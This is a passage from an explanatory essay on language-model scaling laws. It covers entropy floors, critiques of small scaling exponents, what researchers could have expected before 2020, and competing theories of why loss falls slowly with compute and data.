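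Converting to bits per byte largely removes the effect of the tokenizer. Context length is a deeper problem, because the floor may keep falling as context grows. Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's results in 1990 and conjectured that uncertainty about the next character falls to zero with unlimited context. Ren and colleagues could not rule this out. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek tested the conjecture at much greater lengths, using four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, though on poetry it did seem to level off.

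This limits what a fitted floor can mean, although it doesn't show that the entropy reaches zero. Scheibner and colleagues note that the decline is much slower than short contexts would suggest, and a model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. The constant in a scaling law is the limit for models that read a given amount of context, so a developer who lengthens the context may lower it. The claim that no amount of compute can halve a large model's total loss therefore holds only while the text and the context length stay fixed.

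### Coveney and Succi's wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, judge language models by the standards of numerical simulation, where researchers describe a method by how fast its error falls as they add resources. For Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, the exponent is 1/2, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times more samples. Scientists already regard that as a lot of computation.

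For language models, Coveney and Succi assume an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous because Kaplan and colleagues' exponents are all lower. At that exponent, cutting the error tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times the resources, and at the compute exponent of 0.05 it takes 10²⁰ times. They conclude that raising the models' reliability to the standards of scientific inquiry is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

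Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, restate the case in terms of halving the error, which takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources at an exponent of 0.1. They then answer the common objection that the loss is unlike a numerical error because developers don't try to drive it to zero. Coveney and Succi had conceded part of this objection in 2025, when they called the loss a "pseudo-metric" because zero loss may not be desirable and slightly wrong predictions often do no harm.

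The reply is that a floor, which they call a pedestal, doesn't help. Write x = 1/N, where N is the amount of a resource, and let p be the floor divided by the loss at N = 1. After rescaling so that the loss at N = 1 equals 1, the law becomes

L(x) = p + (1 − p) x^α

The running exponent is the slope of this curve on logarithmic axes at a given point:

α_p(x) = x L′(x)/L(x) = α × (1 − p) x^α / [p + (1 − p) x^α]

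The fraction on the right is the excess as a share of the total loss, so this is the earlier formula for the slope of the total loss in different notation. The exponent starts close to α and falls towards zero as N grows. With α = 1/3, which Succi and colleagues use to approximate the Chinchilla exponents, the floor makes up more than half of the total loss once N passes ((1 − p)/p)³, or only about a million for p = 0.01. They conclude that the better Chinchilla exponent is irrelevant at the scale of modern models, and that building ever larger ones would lead to "energy burnout".

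The crossover does come early, at model and dataset sizes that are tiny by current standards. The refitted constants give p ≈ 0.004 for model size, less than half the value in that example, but the penalty for size still drops below the floor at about 9 million parameters, and the penalty for data at about 230 million tokens.

Their case looks stronger after correcting for the fact that the exponent of 1/3 applies to parameters or tokens separately, while a developer pays for both. In the worked example at 10²⁴ FLOP, the running exponent for compute is only about 0.013. With that exponent, the halving formula gives more than 10²³ times the compute, and even that would not be enough under the refitted law.

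### What the running exponent measures

The running exponent is a poor guide to returns, as a program that learns the bias of a coin shows. Suppose the coin is fair and the program estimates the probability of heads by counting. After N tosses, its excess loss averages about 1/(2N) nats, so its total loss is about 0.693 + 1/(2N). Doubling the number of tosses halves the excess, which is an excellent return, but after 1,000 tosses the running exponent of the total loss is only about 0.0007. By the pedestal argument, the program has stopped making useful progress, even though it has learned nearly everything there is to learn about the coin.

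The running exponent of a language model shrinks for the same reason, while the factor by which compute must grow to halve the excess stays constant. Succi and colleagues treat a pedestal as a defect because, in numerical analysis, an error that doesn't vanish usually means that something is wrong with the method. For a language model, the error that should vanish is the excess, the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and it does vanish in the fitted laws.

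*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) draws a related conclusion about planning. It argues that at large enough budgets the fitted loss is almost entirely floor, so every split of compute between model size and data becomes equally effective and the scaling law no longer helps developers choose. The splits do give nearly the same total loss in nats, but a poor one can still raise the excess over the floor by a fixed percentage, and making up the difference still means multiplying the compute. Whether such small differences matter depends on how they affect users, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

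### What survives of the argument

The price of improvement is still steep. The table compares the exponents in the dispute.

| Quantity | Exponent | Resources to halve it | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo error | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Excess loss, refitted law | 0.178 | 49 times | about 400,000 times |
| Excess loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 90 times | about 3 million times |
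| Coveney and Succi's reference value | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.05 | about a million times | 10²⁰ times |

Even this comparison may be too favorable to language models. When a model's probabilities are close to the true ones, the excess loss is roughly proportional to the square of the errors in those probabilities. In the coin example, the error in the estimated probability falls as 1/√N, the Monte Carlo rate, while the excess falls as 1/N. A fair comparison with Monte Carlo would therefore halve the exponent for language models, from 0.178 to about 0.089. Halving the typical error in a probability would then take about 2,400 (49²) times as much compute. This calculation is rough because a model's errors are not small everywhere, but it suggests that an exponent near 0.1 is reasonable for some purposes, though for a different reason than Coveney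 and Succi give.

Their conclusion about scientific reliability also depends on how the loss relates to the rate of wrong answers, and the exponents don't show that. A low average loss doesn't guarantee reliable answers. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has ten places where a mistake would ruin it, and a model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at each. If it samples from those probabilities, it will ruin about one answer in ten. But those ten places add only 0.0001 nats per token to its average loss on the right answer, which is far too little to notice.

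The floor on the loss isn't a floor on mistakes either. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt resolves:

R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the output and I(X; Y) is the information that the prompt X gives about it. No model of any size can exceed the ceiling. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, the ceiling is 1 if we judge an output by whether it works. Many different programs can meet one specification, so the exact text stays unpredictable and its loss has a floor, but a perfect model would still produce a working program every time. If the prompt leaves out relevant facts, adding them raises the ceiling. For creative writing and open-ended advice, the ceiling stays below 1 because the quality of an answer depends partly on the reader's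 taste.

Much of the quantitative work that Coveney and Succi have in mind has right or wrong answers, so the unpredictability of text doesn't prevent reliability there. But a ceiling of 1 doesn't tell us how much compute it takes to approach it, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* also proves that errors can build up over a long output, especially when distant parts depend on each other. Checking the output along the way can limit the build-up. Coveney and Succi themselves see promise in systems where a language model proposes a step and other components evaluate it. Such a system can become more reliable without any fall in the model's loss, so the compute needed to halve the loss doesn't determine the compute needed for a trustworthy answer.

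## What did people expect before the scaling laws were published?

Toby Ord thinks people who hadn't yet seen the scaling laws would have been disappointed to learn that halving the loss takes a million times more compute. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he guessed that, if asked how much extra compute they hoped it would take, they would have named a figure below a million. His guess is about people's hopes, which may differ from their predictions. But researchers had published theorems, measurements and projections that show what an informed person could have expected. The theorems were consistent with far smaller figures, though the best measurements for language models pointed to figures above a million.

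### The rates in classical learning theory

Learning theory studies how a program's error on new cases shrinks as it sees more examples. In its standard results, the error falls as 1/√n or 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

The 1/√n rate comes from averaging, as in Monte Carlo methods. The average of n independent readings has 1/n of the variance of a single reading, so its typical error is 1/√n as large. The same limit applies when a learning program compares candidate rules by their average error on n examples, because it can't reliably distinguish rules whose true error rates differ by much less than 1/√n.

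The 1/n rate applies when one of the candidate rules is perfect, so that the program can discard any rule that makes a single mistake. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of cases gets through n examples without a mistake with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

With H candidate rules, the chance that any rule this bad survives is at most about H × e^(−εn). Holding that chance at a small fixed value δ gives

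ε = ln(H/δ)/n

Twice as many examples therefore halve the error rate that the program can rule out.

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues reviewed this literature and found that most of it gave exponents of 0.5 or 1. They thought the theorems were of little use to practitioners because the assumptions were often too strict for real applications. Some theorems require that at least one available model fits the data correctly, and others require that the training set is much larger than the model's capacity.

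These rates are for data, and compute grows faster than data. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues reasoned that a network with more parameters than training examples has to grow at least in step with its data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows as n². At the 1/√n rate, halving the error takes four times the examples and four times the parameters, or 16 times the compute. Compute therefore grows as the fourth power of performance, which they define as 1 divided by the error. At the 1/n rate, the same reasoning gives four times the compute.

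Thompson and colleagues presented the fourth power as a lower bound, so a theorist who answered "16 times" to Ord's question would have been giving the minimum. In their 2022 revision of the paper, they added that the true requirement might even be exponential, as in weather forecasting.

The theorems also describe the gap between a program and the best rule available to it, so they should be compared with the excess loss rather than the total loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, halving the excess loss takes about 49 times as much compute. That is 3 times the theoretical figure at one rate and 12 times at the other, a much smaller difference than the millionfold figure suggests.

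### Measurements before 2020

For years, experiments had shown that adding training data reduced error slowly. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using growing portions of a billion-word collection of text. Hestness and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that error falls as a power law in the amount of data. They also cite a 2017 paper on image classification, in which Sun and colleagues concluded that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points.

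Logarithmic returns are hard to tell apart from a power law with a small exponent. With an exponent of 0.066, ten times more data cuts the error to 86 percent of its starting value, and a hundred times more cuts it to 74 percent. A logarithmic curve with the same endpoints gives 87 percent at ten times the data. Few experiments could detect a difference of one percentage point, so reports of logarithmic returns were compatible with the small exponents that later studies measured.

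Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu made the first broad set of measurements. They took leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they shuffled the training data and cut it into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They searched for the model size that gave the lowest error for each subset, always measuring error on the same held-out examples. They also removed training techniques that might limit what a model could learn. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

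| Task | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, best of five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Image classification, single guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Language modelling by character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Language modelling by word | 0.066 | about 36,000 times |

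One measure of image classification came close to the theoretical exponent of 0.5. Language modelling was the furthest from it, and two quite different designs for word-level models had almost exactly the same exponent. For character-level models, a different training algorithm lowered the error by about 5 percent but hardly changed the exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded in 2017 that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy".

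Part of the gap between theory and measurement comes from the choice between total and excess error. In their translation experiments, Hestness and colleagues first trained models of two fixed sizes and fitted a power law plus a constant, which stood for the error that a model of that size could never remove. The exponents for the excess error above that constant were 0.36 and 0.30, so halving it took 7 to 10 times the data. They got the exponent of 0.128 by fitting a curve with no constant to the best model at each amount of data. The exponents for language models also describe total loss.

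### A projection for language models

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used these curves to work out what it would take to reach targets set by specialists. The best word-level models at the time had a loss of 3.37 nats per word. The target was 2.48, close to estimated lower bounds on the entropy of English, which would cut the perplexity from 29 to 12. With an exponent of 0.066, the data would have to grow by a factor of

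(3.37/2.48)^(1/0.066) ≈ 100

The best model size grew as the 0.68th power of the amount of data, so the model would have to be about 23 times larger. It would have 23.8 billion parameters and train on 77 billion words. One pass through that text would take about 84 years on a single accelerator (a chip built for this kind of arithmetic).

At the speed they assumed for the chip, 31,000 days comes to about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP. They didn't think this was hopeless. In a case study, they cut a pass to about 7 days by switching to a more efficient version of the network and dividing the work among 2,048 accelerators.

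Developers soon went well beyond that scale. In 2020, OpenAI, where Kaplan and colleagues did their work, presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than nine times the projected pass. GPT-3's loss per token isn't directly comparable with the target, which is a loss per word.

The same constants give a cost for halving the loss:

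data: 2^(1/0.066) ≈ 36,000 times

parameters: 36,000^0.68 ≈ 1,260 times

compute: 36,000 × 1,260 ≈ 46 million times

Their constants for character-level models give a factor of about 1.5 million. A close reader in 2019 could therefore have answered Ord's question with anything from 1.5 million to 46 million. The upper end is very rough, because an exponent of 0.076 instead of 0.066 would lower the word-level figure to about 4.5 million. But even the lower end is above the million that Kaplan and colleagues reported the following year, so on this evidence their law was better news than such a reader should have expected.

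Much of the improvement over the word-level figure came from using compute more efficiently. Hestness and colleagues used the best model size for a given amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, which led them to train large models on relatively little text and stop early. The closest comparison to the 46 million figure comes from their separate laws for model size and data, which together imply about 14 million times the compute (9,100 × 1,500). So better exponents cut the compute needed roughly threefold, and the change in training policy cut it by another factor of about 14. That second reduction lasts only until data becomes the bottleneck.

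### Image recognition and other fields

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same kind of relation across whole fields. They reviewed 1,058 papers and compared each model's error with the computation it used. Their best data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs sort into 1,000 categories. Computation on ImageNet had grown as about the ninth power of performance, so each halving of the error took about 2⁹, or 512, times as much computation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the power ran from 7 to 13.9, which means between about 130 and 15,000 times as much.

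The ninth power describes the computation needed to pass an image through the network once, not the computation needed to train it. When Thompson and colleagues used the capacity of the training hardware instead, they got roughly a 14th power, or about 16,000 times as much computation for each halving of the error. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, an article for engineers, that NASNet-A in 2018 had half the error rate of AlexNet in 2012 and used more than 1,000 times as much computing, which falls between the two estimates.

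Thompson and colleagues estimated much higher powers, around 50, for detecting objects in images, finding names in text and translating. With a 50th power, each halving of the error would take about 10¹⁵ times the computation. Kaplan and colleagues' millionfold figure corresponds to a 20th power, which would have looked ordinary for deep learning to someone who had read Thompson and colleagues' survey.

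These estimates were unstable, though. In the 2022 revision, which used more data, Thompson and colleagues put the ImageNet exponent at about 12.5, which means that halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much computation. The exponent for object detection fell from around 50 to 16. The estimates also included the effect of better methods, since later models used those as well as more hardware. When Thompson and colleagues allowed for the year of publication, they found that three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation. This adjustment raised the ImageNet exponent to 15.5, or about 46,000 times as much computation per halving.

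Thompson and colleagues' cost forecasts proved much too high. On the trend up to 2020, ImageNet error would fall to 5 percent by 2025, and they calculated that training such a model would take 10²⁸ FLOP and cost 100 billion dollars. They didn't expect anyone to pay that, and thought researchers would either find more efficient methods or make much slower progress. Two years after the first version of the paper, they revised the estimate for the same target to about a billion dollars. For a 30 percent error rate in object detection, their estimate fell from 10¹⁵ dollars to about a million.

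No model seems to have reached the 5 percent error rate by the predicted date. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), a ranking updated in May 2026, lists a model called CoCa first, with 91 percent accuracy. Its 9 percent error rate matches the best result in the 2022 revision. The ranking covers only 22 models and may have missed a better one, but it fits the prediction of slower progress.

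Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos had made a much more optimistic projection for the same 5 percent target. They estimated that it would take 81 times as many images and 84 days per pass on one accelerator. Even a hundred passes would take only about 10²² FLOP, a million times less than Thompson and colleagues' figure, though both groups were careful and extrapolated from real measurements. The lower figure now looks much too low, since in the 2022 revision even a 9 percent error rate takes about 10²³ FLOP.

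The target of 5 percent error may have been a poor one. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet test images and judged about 12 percent of the original labels to be wrong. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category. If 12 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that disagrees with only 9 percent of the labels must repeat the labellers' mistakes on at least 3 percent of the images, and a model that reached 5 percent would have to repeat them on at least 7 percent. Hestness and colleagues had warned in 2017 that mislabelled examples would put a floor under the error, which a simple power law does not include.

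### Who would have been surprised, and by what

The slope would have surprised someone who knew only the classical rates and took them as predictions. Ord's guess is plausible for such a person, and probably for most people outside the field. It is wrong for anyone who had read the Baidu papers and done the arithmetic, because the published exponents for language were already as small as the ones Kaplan and colleagues found.

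The Baidu group's readers might have been surprised by how far the power-law trend continued. The group's word-level experiments covered a 400-fold range of data. Near the top of that range, the results began to drift away from the power law, and Hestness and colleagues had to retune the training of their larger models to bring the results back in line. They also expected every real learning curve to flatten eventually. Kaplan and colleagues then reported a trend in compute that ran for several more factors of ten without visible flattening.

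The founders of OpenAI seem to have expected deep learning to keep improving with scale. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, recalling an almost religious belief that it would. MacKenzie describes the 2020 scaling laws as a test of that belief on the company's own models. Altman was speaking in hindsight, but the general view was on record by 2019, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Wired* that the disappointing results of early networks had turned out to be "mainly a question of scale". Neither of them estimated how much more compute each further improvement would take.

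Many academics might have been most surprised that anyone paid for experiments this large. Ord suggested to 80,000 Hours that most computer scientists who saw a scaling curve would have noticed that good performance required a larger experiment than any university department had ever run, and would have looked for another approach. The people who went ahead saw that the cost was small for a company. In 2021, Thompson and colleagues still saw GPT-3's training cost of more than $4 million as a sign that costs were becoming a constraint. OpenAI had found a mistake in its work on the model but didn't fix it because retraining would have cost too much.

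## Why does the loss fall so slowly?

Nobody has established why the exponents for language models are so small. Some researchers attribute them to the text, which may vary in too many ways, contain too many rare patterns, or have useful clues too far apart. Others attribute them to the network and the way it trains. A new network design might raise the exponents if the network is the cause, but they would be hard to raise this way if the cause is the text.

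### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, start from the number of independent ways the data vary. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. These points lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, called a manifold. The surface's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

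Suppose the network cuts this surface into small cells and uses a simple rule in each. If the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the cells have sides of length s, the number of cells is

N = s^(−d)

Halving the width of the cells therefore takes 2^d times as many of them, and about 2^d times as many parameters. If the rule in each cell is a straight-line approximation to a smooth function, its error is proportional to s², and the square of the error to s⁴. The excess loss behaves like a squared error when the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, so

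L − E ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The scaling exponent for parameters is then 4/d. With d = 4, doubling the parameters halves the excess. With d = 40, the exponent is 0.1. Halving the excess still requires cells only 16 percent narrower, but in 40 dimensions that takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many cells.

Classical learning theory has a similar result for data. When the learner chooses from a limited set of rules, the error falls as 1/√n or 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. When the learner knows only that the true relation is smooth, the exponent is 2r/(2r + d), where r measures the smoothness and d is the number of input dimensions (Novikov, 2026, *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*). With r = 2 and d = 40, the exponent is about 0.09, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

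Sharma and Kaplan confirmed their formula on small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could vary d. For language models, they estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the network's last hidden layer. Such estimates become very uncertain when d is large, so Sharma and Kaplan reported only a lower bound.

That makes the formula hard to test on text. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, which would require a d of about 53. The refitted Chinchilla exponent, 0.348, would require a d of about 12. Succi and colleagues suggest that d is about 100, which gives an exponent of 0.04, so halving the excess would take about 34 million times as many parameters. But they treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, and every measured value is consistent with a limit of 0.04.

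They also point out that the formula assumes smooth data. By analogy with turbulent fluids, they suggest an exponent of 4h/d for rough data, where h is 1 for a smooth signal and about 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent flow. Data that rough would cut the exponent to a third of its value for smooth data, though they don't claim that language models behave like turbulence.

### Rare patterns

Text has a few very common patterns and an enormous number of rare ones. By Zipf's law, for instance, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is its frequency rank. If facts and skills are similarly distributed, a model learns the common ones early, and each further improvement depends on rarer ones.

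To turn this into an exponent, suppose the pattern with rank k appears in a training example with probability

p_k = ζ × k^(−(1+β))

where β is above zero and ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that the model learns a pattern the first time it sees it. After D examples it has probably seen every pattern with a probability above 1/D, which means the first K, where

K ≈ (ζD)^(1/(1+β))

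The chance that a new example contains a pattern the model hasn't learned is the sum of the remaining probabilities. That sum is proportional to K^(−β), so

unlearned share ∝ D^(−β/(1+β))

With β = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3, and Novikov's exact version of the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Patterns probably learned | New examples with an unlearned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 53 | 9.4% |
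| 8,000 | about 210 | 4.7% |
| 64,000 | about 840 | 2.4% |

Each halving takes eight times as many examples, because the model has to learn four times as many patterns and the rarest of them are an eighth as common. With β = 0.1, a halving takes 2,048 times as many examples. The loss falls slowly because some patterns are much rarer than others. If a fixed number of patterns were all equally common, the unlearned share would fall exponentially.

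Novikov credits the same formula to Marcus Hutter's learning curve theory (2021) and to the "quantization model" of Michaud and colleagues (2023), in which a network learns discrete skills, the most frequently needed first. Researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had found the formula independently.

We can't measure β directly, because nobody has a list of the facts and skills in text, but we can check it indirectly using model size. If each pattern takes up a fixed number of parameters, K is proportional to the size of the model, and the exponent for parameters is β itself. The exponent for data, β/(1+β), must be smaller. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.348, the data exponent should be 0.258, but the measured value is 0.366, well outside the margin of error. Kaplan and colleagues also found a larger exponent for data than for parameters. The original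 Chinchilla constants are closer to the theory, with a predicted data exponent of 0.25 and a measured one of 0.28.

This simple version is therefore probably wrong for large models, at least in its details. It treats every pattern as separate and, as Novikov acknowledges, leaves out generalisation and the transfer of skills, which are a large part of what networks do.

Uneven token frequencies can produce a scaling law on real text, at least in a simple model. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a model that predicts each token from only the one before it and has limited room to represent the vocabulary. They derived the model's error from its width, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of text, WikiText2 and OpenWebText. However, modern language models use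 far more than one token of context.

### Using context from further back

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. They propose that more training data lets a model use tokens from further back in the text.

One property is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. At a distance of n tokens, its strength is proportional to n^(−β). This β is a different constant from the one for rare patterns. A model that trains on P tokens sees these correlations through random sampling noise, which is proportional to 1/√P. It can detect a correlation only where n^(−β) is above the noise, so its usable context is

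n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The other property is how much the extra context helps. With n tokens of context, the entropy of the next token exceeds its long-run limit by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives

L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times |
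| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140 times |

On TinyStories, ten times more data makes the usable context 3.7 times as long, which reduces the excess loss to 65 percent of its previous value.

The four researchers then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The loss fell at about the rate predicted by the formula, which has no adjustable constants. To measure the exponent, they trained models with several maximum context lengths, took the lowest loss at each amount of data, and fitted a power law to the early part of the resulting curve. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent agreed with the prediction, within the 95 percent interval, when the fit used up to 10 of the first 12 points. On WikiText, it agreed when the fit used all 8 points.

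They also made a more demanding check by measuring the loss separately for each context length n. The curves were far apart, but they fell onto a single curve after the researchers rescaled the loss and the amount of data by the powers of n given by the theory. An unrelated theory could have the same exponent without implying that the curves would coincide.

The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. On WikiText, the correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the measured β may not apply to larger training sets. The value of γ also comes from the losses of trained models, because long contexts are too varied to count directly. However, several different kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ describes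 the text rather than the models.

### Crowded representations

A network represents far more features of text than its internal space has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, when the network reads one feature it also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. For two random directions in a space of m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so a wider network has less interference.

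Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) concluded that the resulting loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. *Neural Scaling Universality* combines this with a similar result for depth. If a network's layers make similar corrections and their errors partly average out, the loss from limited depth is proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Doubling both width and depth halves both losses but takes eight times as many parameters, so the exponent for parameters is 1/3.

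That is close to the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348. *Neural Scaling Universality* also fits the formula to the losses of Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The formula fits the larger models well, but the evidence on width and depth is less conclusive because the range of sizes is small.

### The one-third law of training time

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(yᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(yⱼ) over all tokens j, where yᵢ is the score of token i. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model has to make that token's score much larger than the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that this requirement slows training.

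Let b be the typical spread of the scores. Once b is large, the model is confident about most inputs, and most of the remaining loss comes from near ties, where the two best candidates have almost the same score. The share of inputs that are near ties is proportional to 1/b, so the loss is too. Training increases b at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/b² up to a constant:

L ∝ 1/b,  db/dτ ∝ 1/b²

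Here τ is training time, measured by adding up the sizes of the training steps. Solving the second equation gives b³ ∝ τ, so

L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

The training signal weakens as the model improves, and each halving of this part of the loss takes eight times as much training, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/3. In a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the exponent for data should also be about 1/3. The Chinchilla estimates are 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in the refit.

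In a one-layer model, Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell as a power law when the correct probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens, and almost exponentially when they were spread out. The power law's exponent stayed at about 1/3 when they gave the data a power-law structure, and when they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits.

*Neural Scaling Universality* also reports the loss of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, at successive stages of training. After a fitted constant is subtracted from each model's loss, the exponents are close to 1/3, with a range of 0.31 to 0.37 for four of the Pythia models. These exponents come from real language models, but like other exponents for the excess loss, they are sensitive to the constant subtracted.

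The first paper attributed the slowdown to the softmax at the model's output. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) found a more likely source in attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token, which also uses softmax. In the largest Pythia model, the scores in some parts of the attention mechanism kept growing at about the predicted rate late in training, while the output scores did not.

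The output softmax can't be the only cause of the slow fall in loss. Researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters to copy another model's output scores directly, which bypasses the output softmax. The loss still ended in a tail with an exponent of about 1/3, and some of the attention scores still grew at about the predicted rate.

### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | Predicted exponent | Resource needed to halve the excess | Test on real text |
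|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension, if d = 40 | 0.1 | 1,024 times the parameters | only a lower bound on d |
| Rare patterns, if β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 8 times the data | close match in a one-token-context model |
| Language statistics | 0.141 to 0.185 | 42 to 140 times the data | close match in small models with short contexts |
| Superposition and depth | 0.33 | 8 times the parameters | fits to the losses of several model families |
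| Softmax | 0.33 | 8 times the training time | training records and internal scores of open models |

The main disagreement is about whether the exponent depends on the text. It does in the accounts based on dimension, rare patterns and language statistics. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues instead that the network's general design fixes the exponents, and that the data change only the constants that multiply the power laws.

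A toy model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how superposition might remove the effect of the data on the exponent. When the network had a separate dimension for each of its 1,024 features, it learned the common features first. With all features equally important, its exponent followed the rare-pattern formula, which gave only 0.09 when frequencies fell as k^(−1.1). When the network had fewer dimensions than features, it learned the features in parallel, and the exponent was about 1 regardless of their frequencies. But the model has no softmax, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it on text. An exponent of 1 is also much larger than any measured for a language model, so something else must slow real training.

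*On the origin of neural scaling laws* also challenges the data-based accounts. It reports that the loss follows a power law even for networks trained on random walks, whose statistics contain no explicit power law. Uneven data therefore aren't necessary for a power law in the loss, though they may still affect the exponent for text.

The accounts could also describe different stages of training. *Neural Scaling Universality* suggests that the data determine the exponent early on, while the model's predictions are still spread out, and that softmax determines it once they become concentrated. That would explain why the small experiments on TinyStories and WikiText gave exponents below 0.2. Repeating them with much more data would test this, because the exponent should rise towards 1/3 if the idea is correct. A simpler possibility is that the language-statistics analysis makes its exponents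 look too small. Liu and colleagues object that it ignores the entropy floor, which could have that effect.

A match between a predicted exponent and a measured one is weak evidence for any of these accounts. Novikov shows that uneven pattern frequencies and uneven learning speeds can produce practically indistinguishable learning curves. It is more informative to test something besides the overall slope, such as the separate curves for each context length or the growth of the attention scores. Only the language-statistics and softmax accounts have passed such tests on real text, and neither has done so at the scale of today's leading models.

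### Can selecting data raise the exponent?

In the rare-pattern account, most examples in ordinary text are wasted because they repeat patterns the model already knows. Novikov calculates the best training mix for a system that will face four situations with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With ten examples, the best mix is about 0.33, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.14. It leaves an expected 4.0 percent of future cases unlearned, compared with 6.8 percent when the training mix matches the future probabilities. With only five examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest situation.

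Applying the same method to the endless list of patterns from earlier raises the exponent from β/(1+β) to β, because with the best mix, the number of patterns learned grows in proportion to the number of examples rather than more slowly. For β = 0.5, a halving then takes four times as many examples instead of eight times as many. But the developer would have to know how common every pattern is and be able to find examples of each one.

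Sorscher and colleagues (2022) reported a larger effect, finding that pruning the training data could make error fall faster than a power law and approach an exponential decline. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest later test on text in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 versions of a web collection by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it, then trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Unlike Sorscher and colleagues, they selected the data once, before training.

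The fitted exponents changed, but stricter filtering didn't consistently raise them. One exponent rose when the researchers removed offensive content, fell when they removed garbled text, and rose again when they removed duplicates. The dimension account suggests the opposite for the last two steps, since removing noise should lower d and removing duplicates should raise it. Some methods that worked best at small scale did worse at larger scale.

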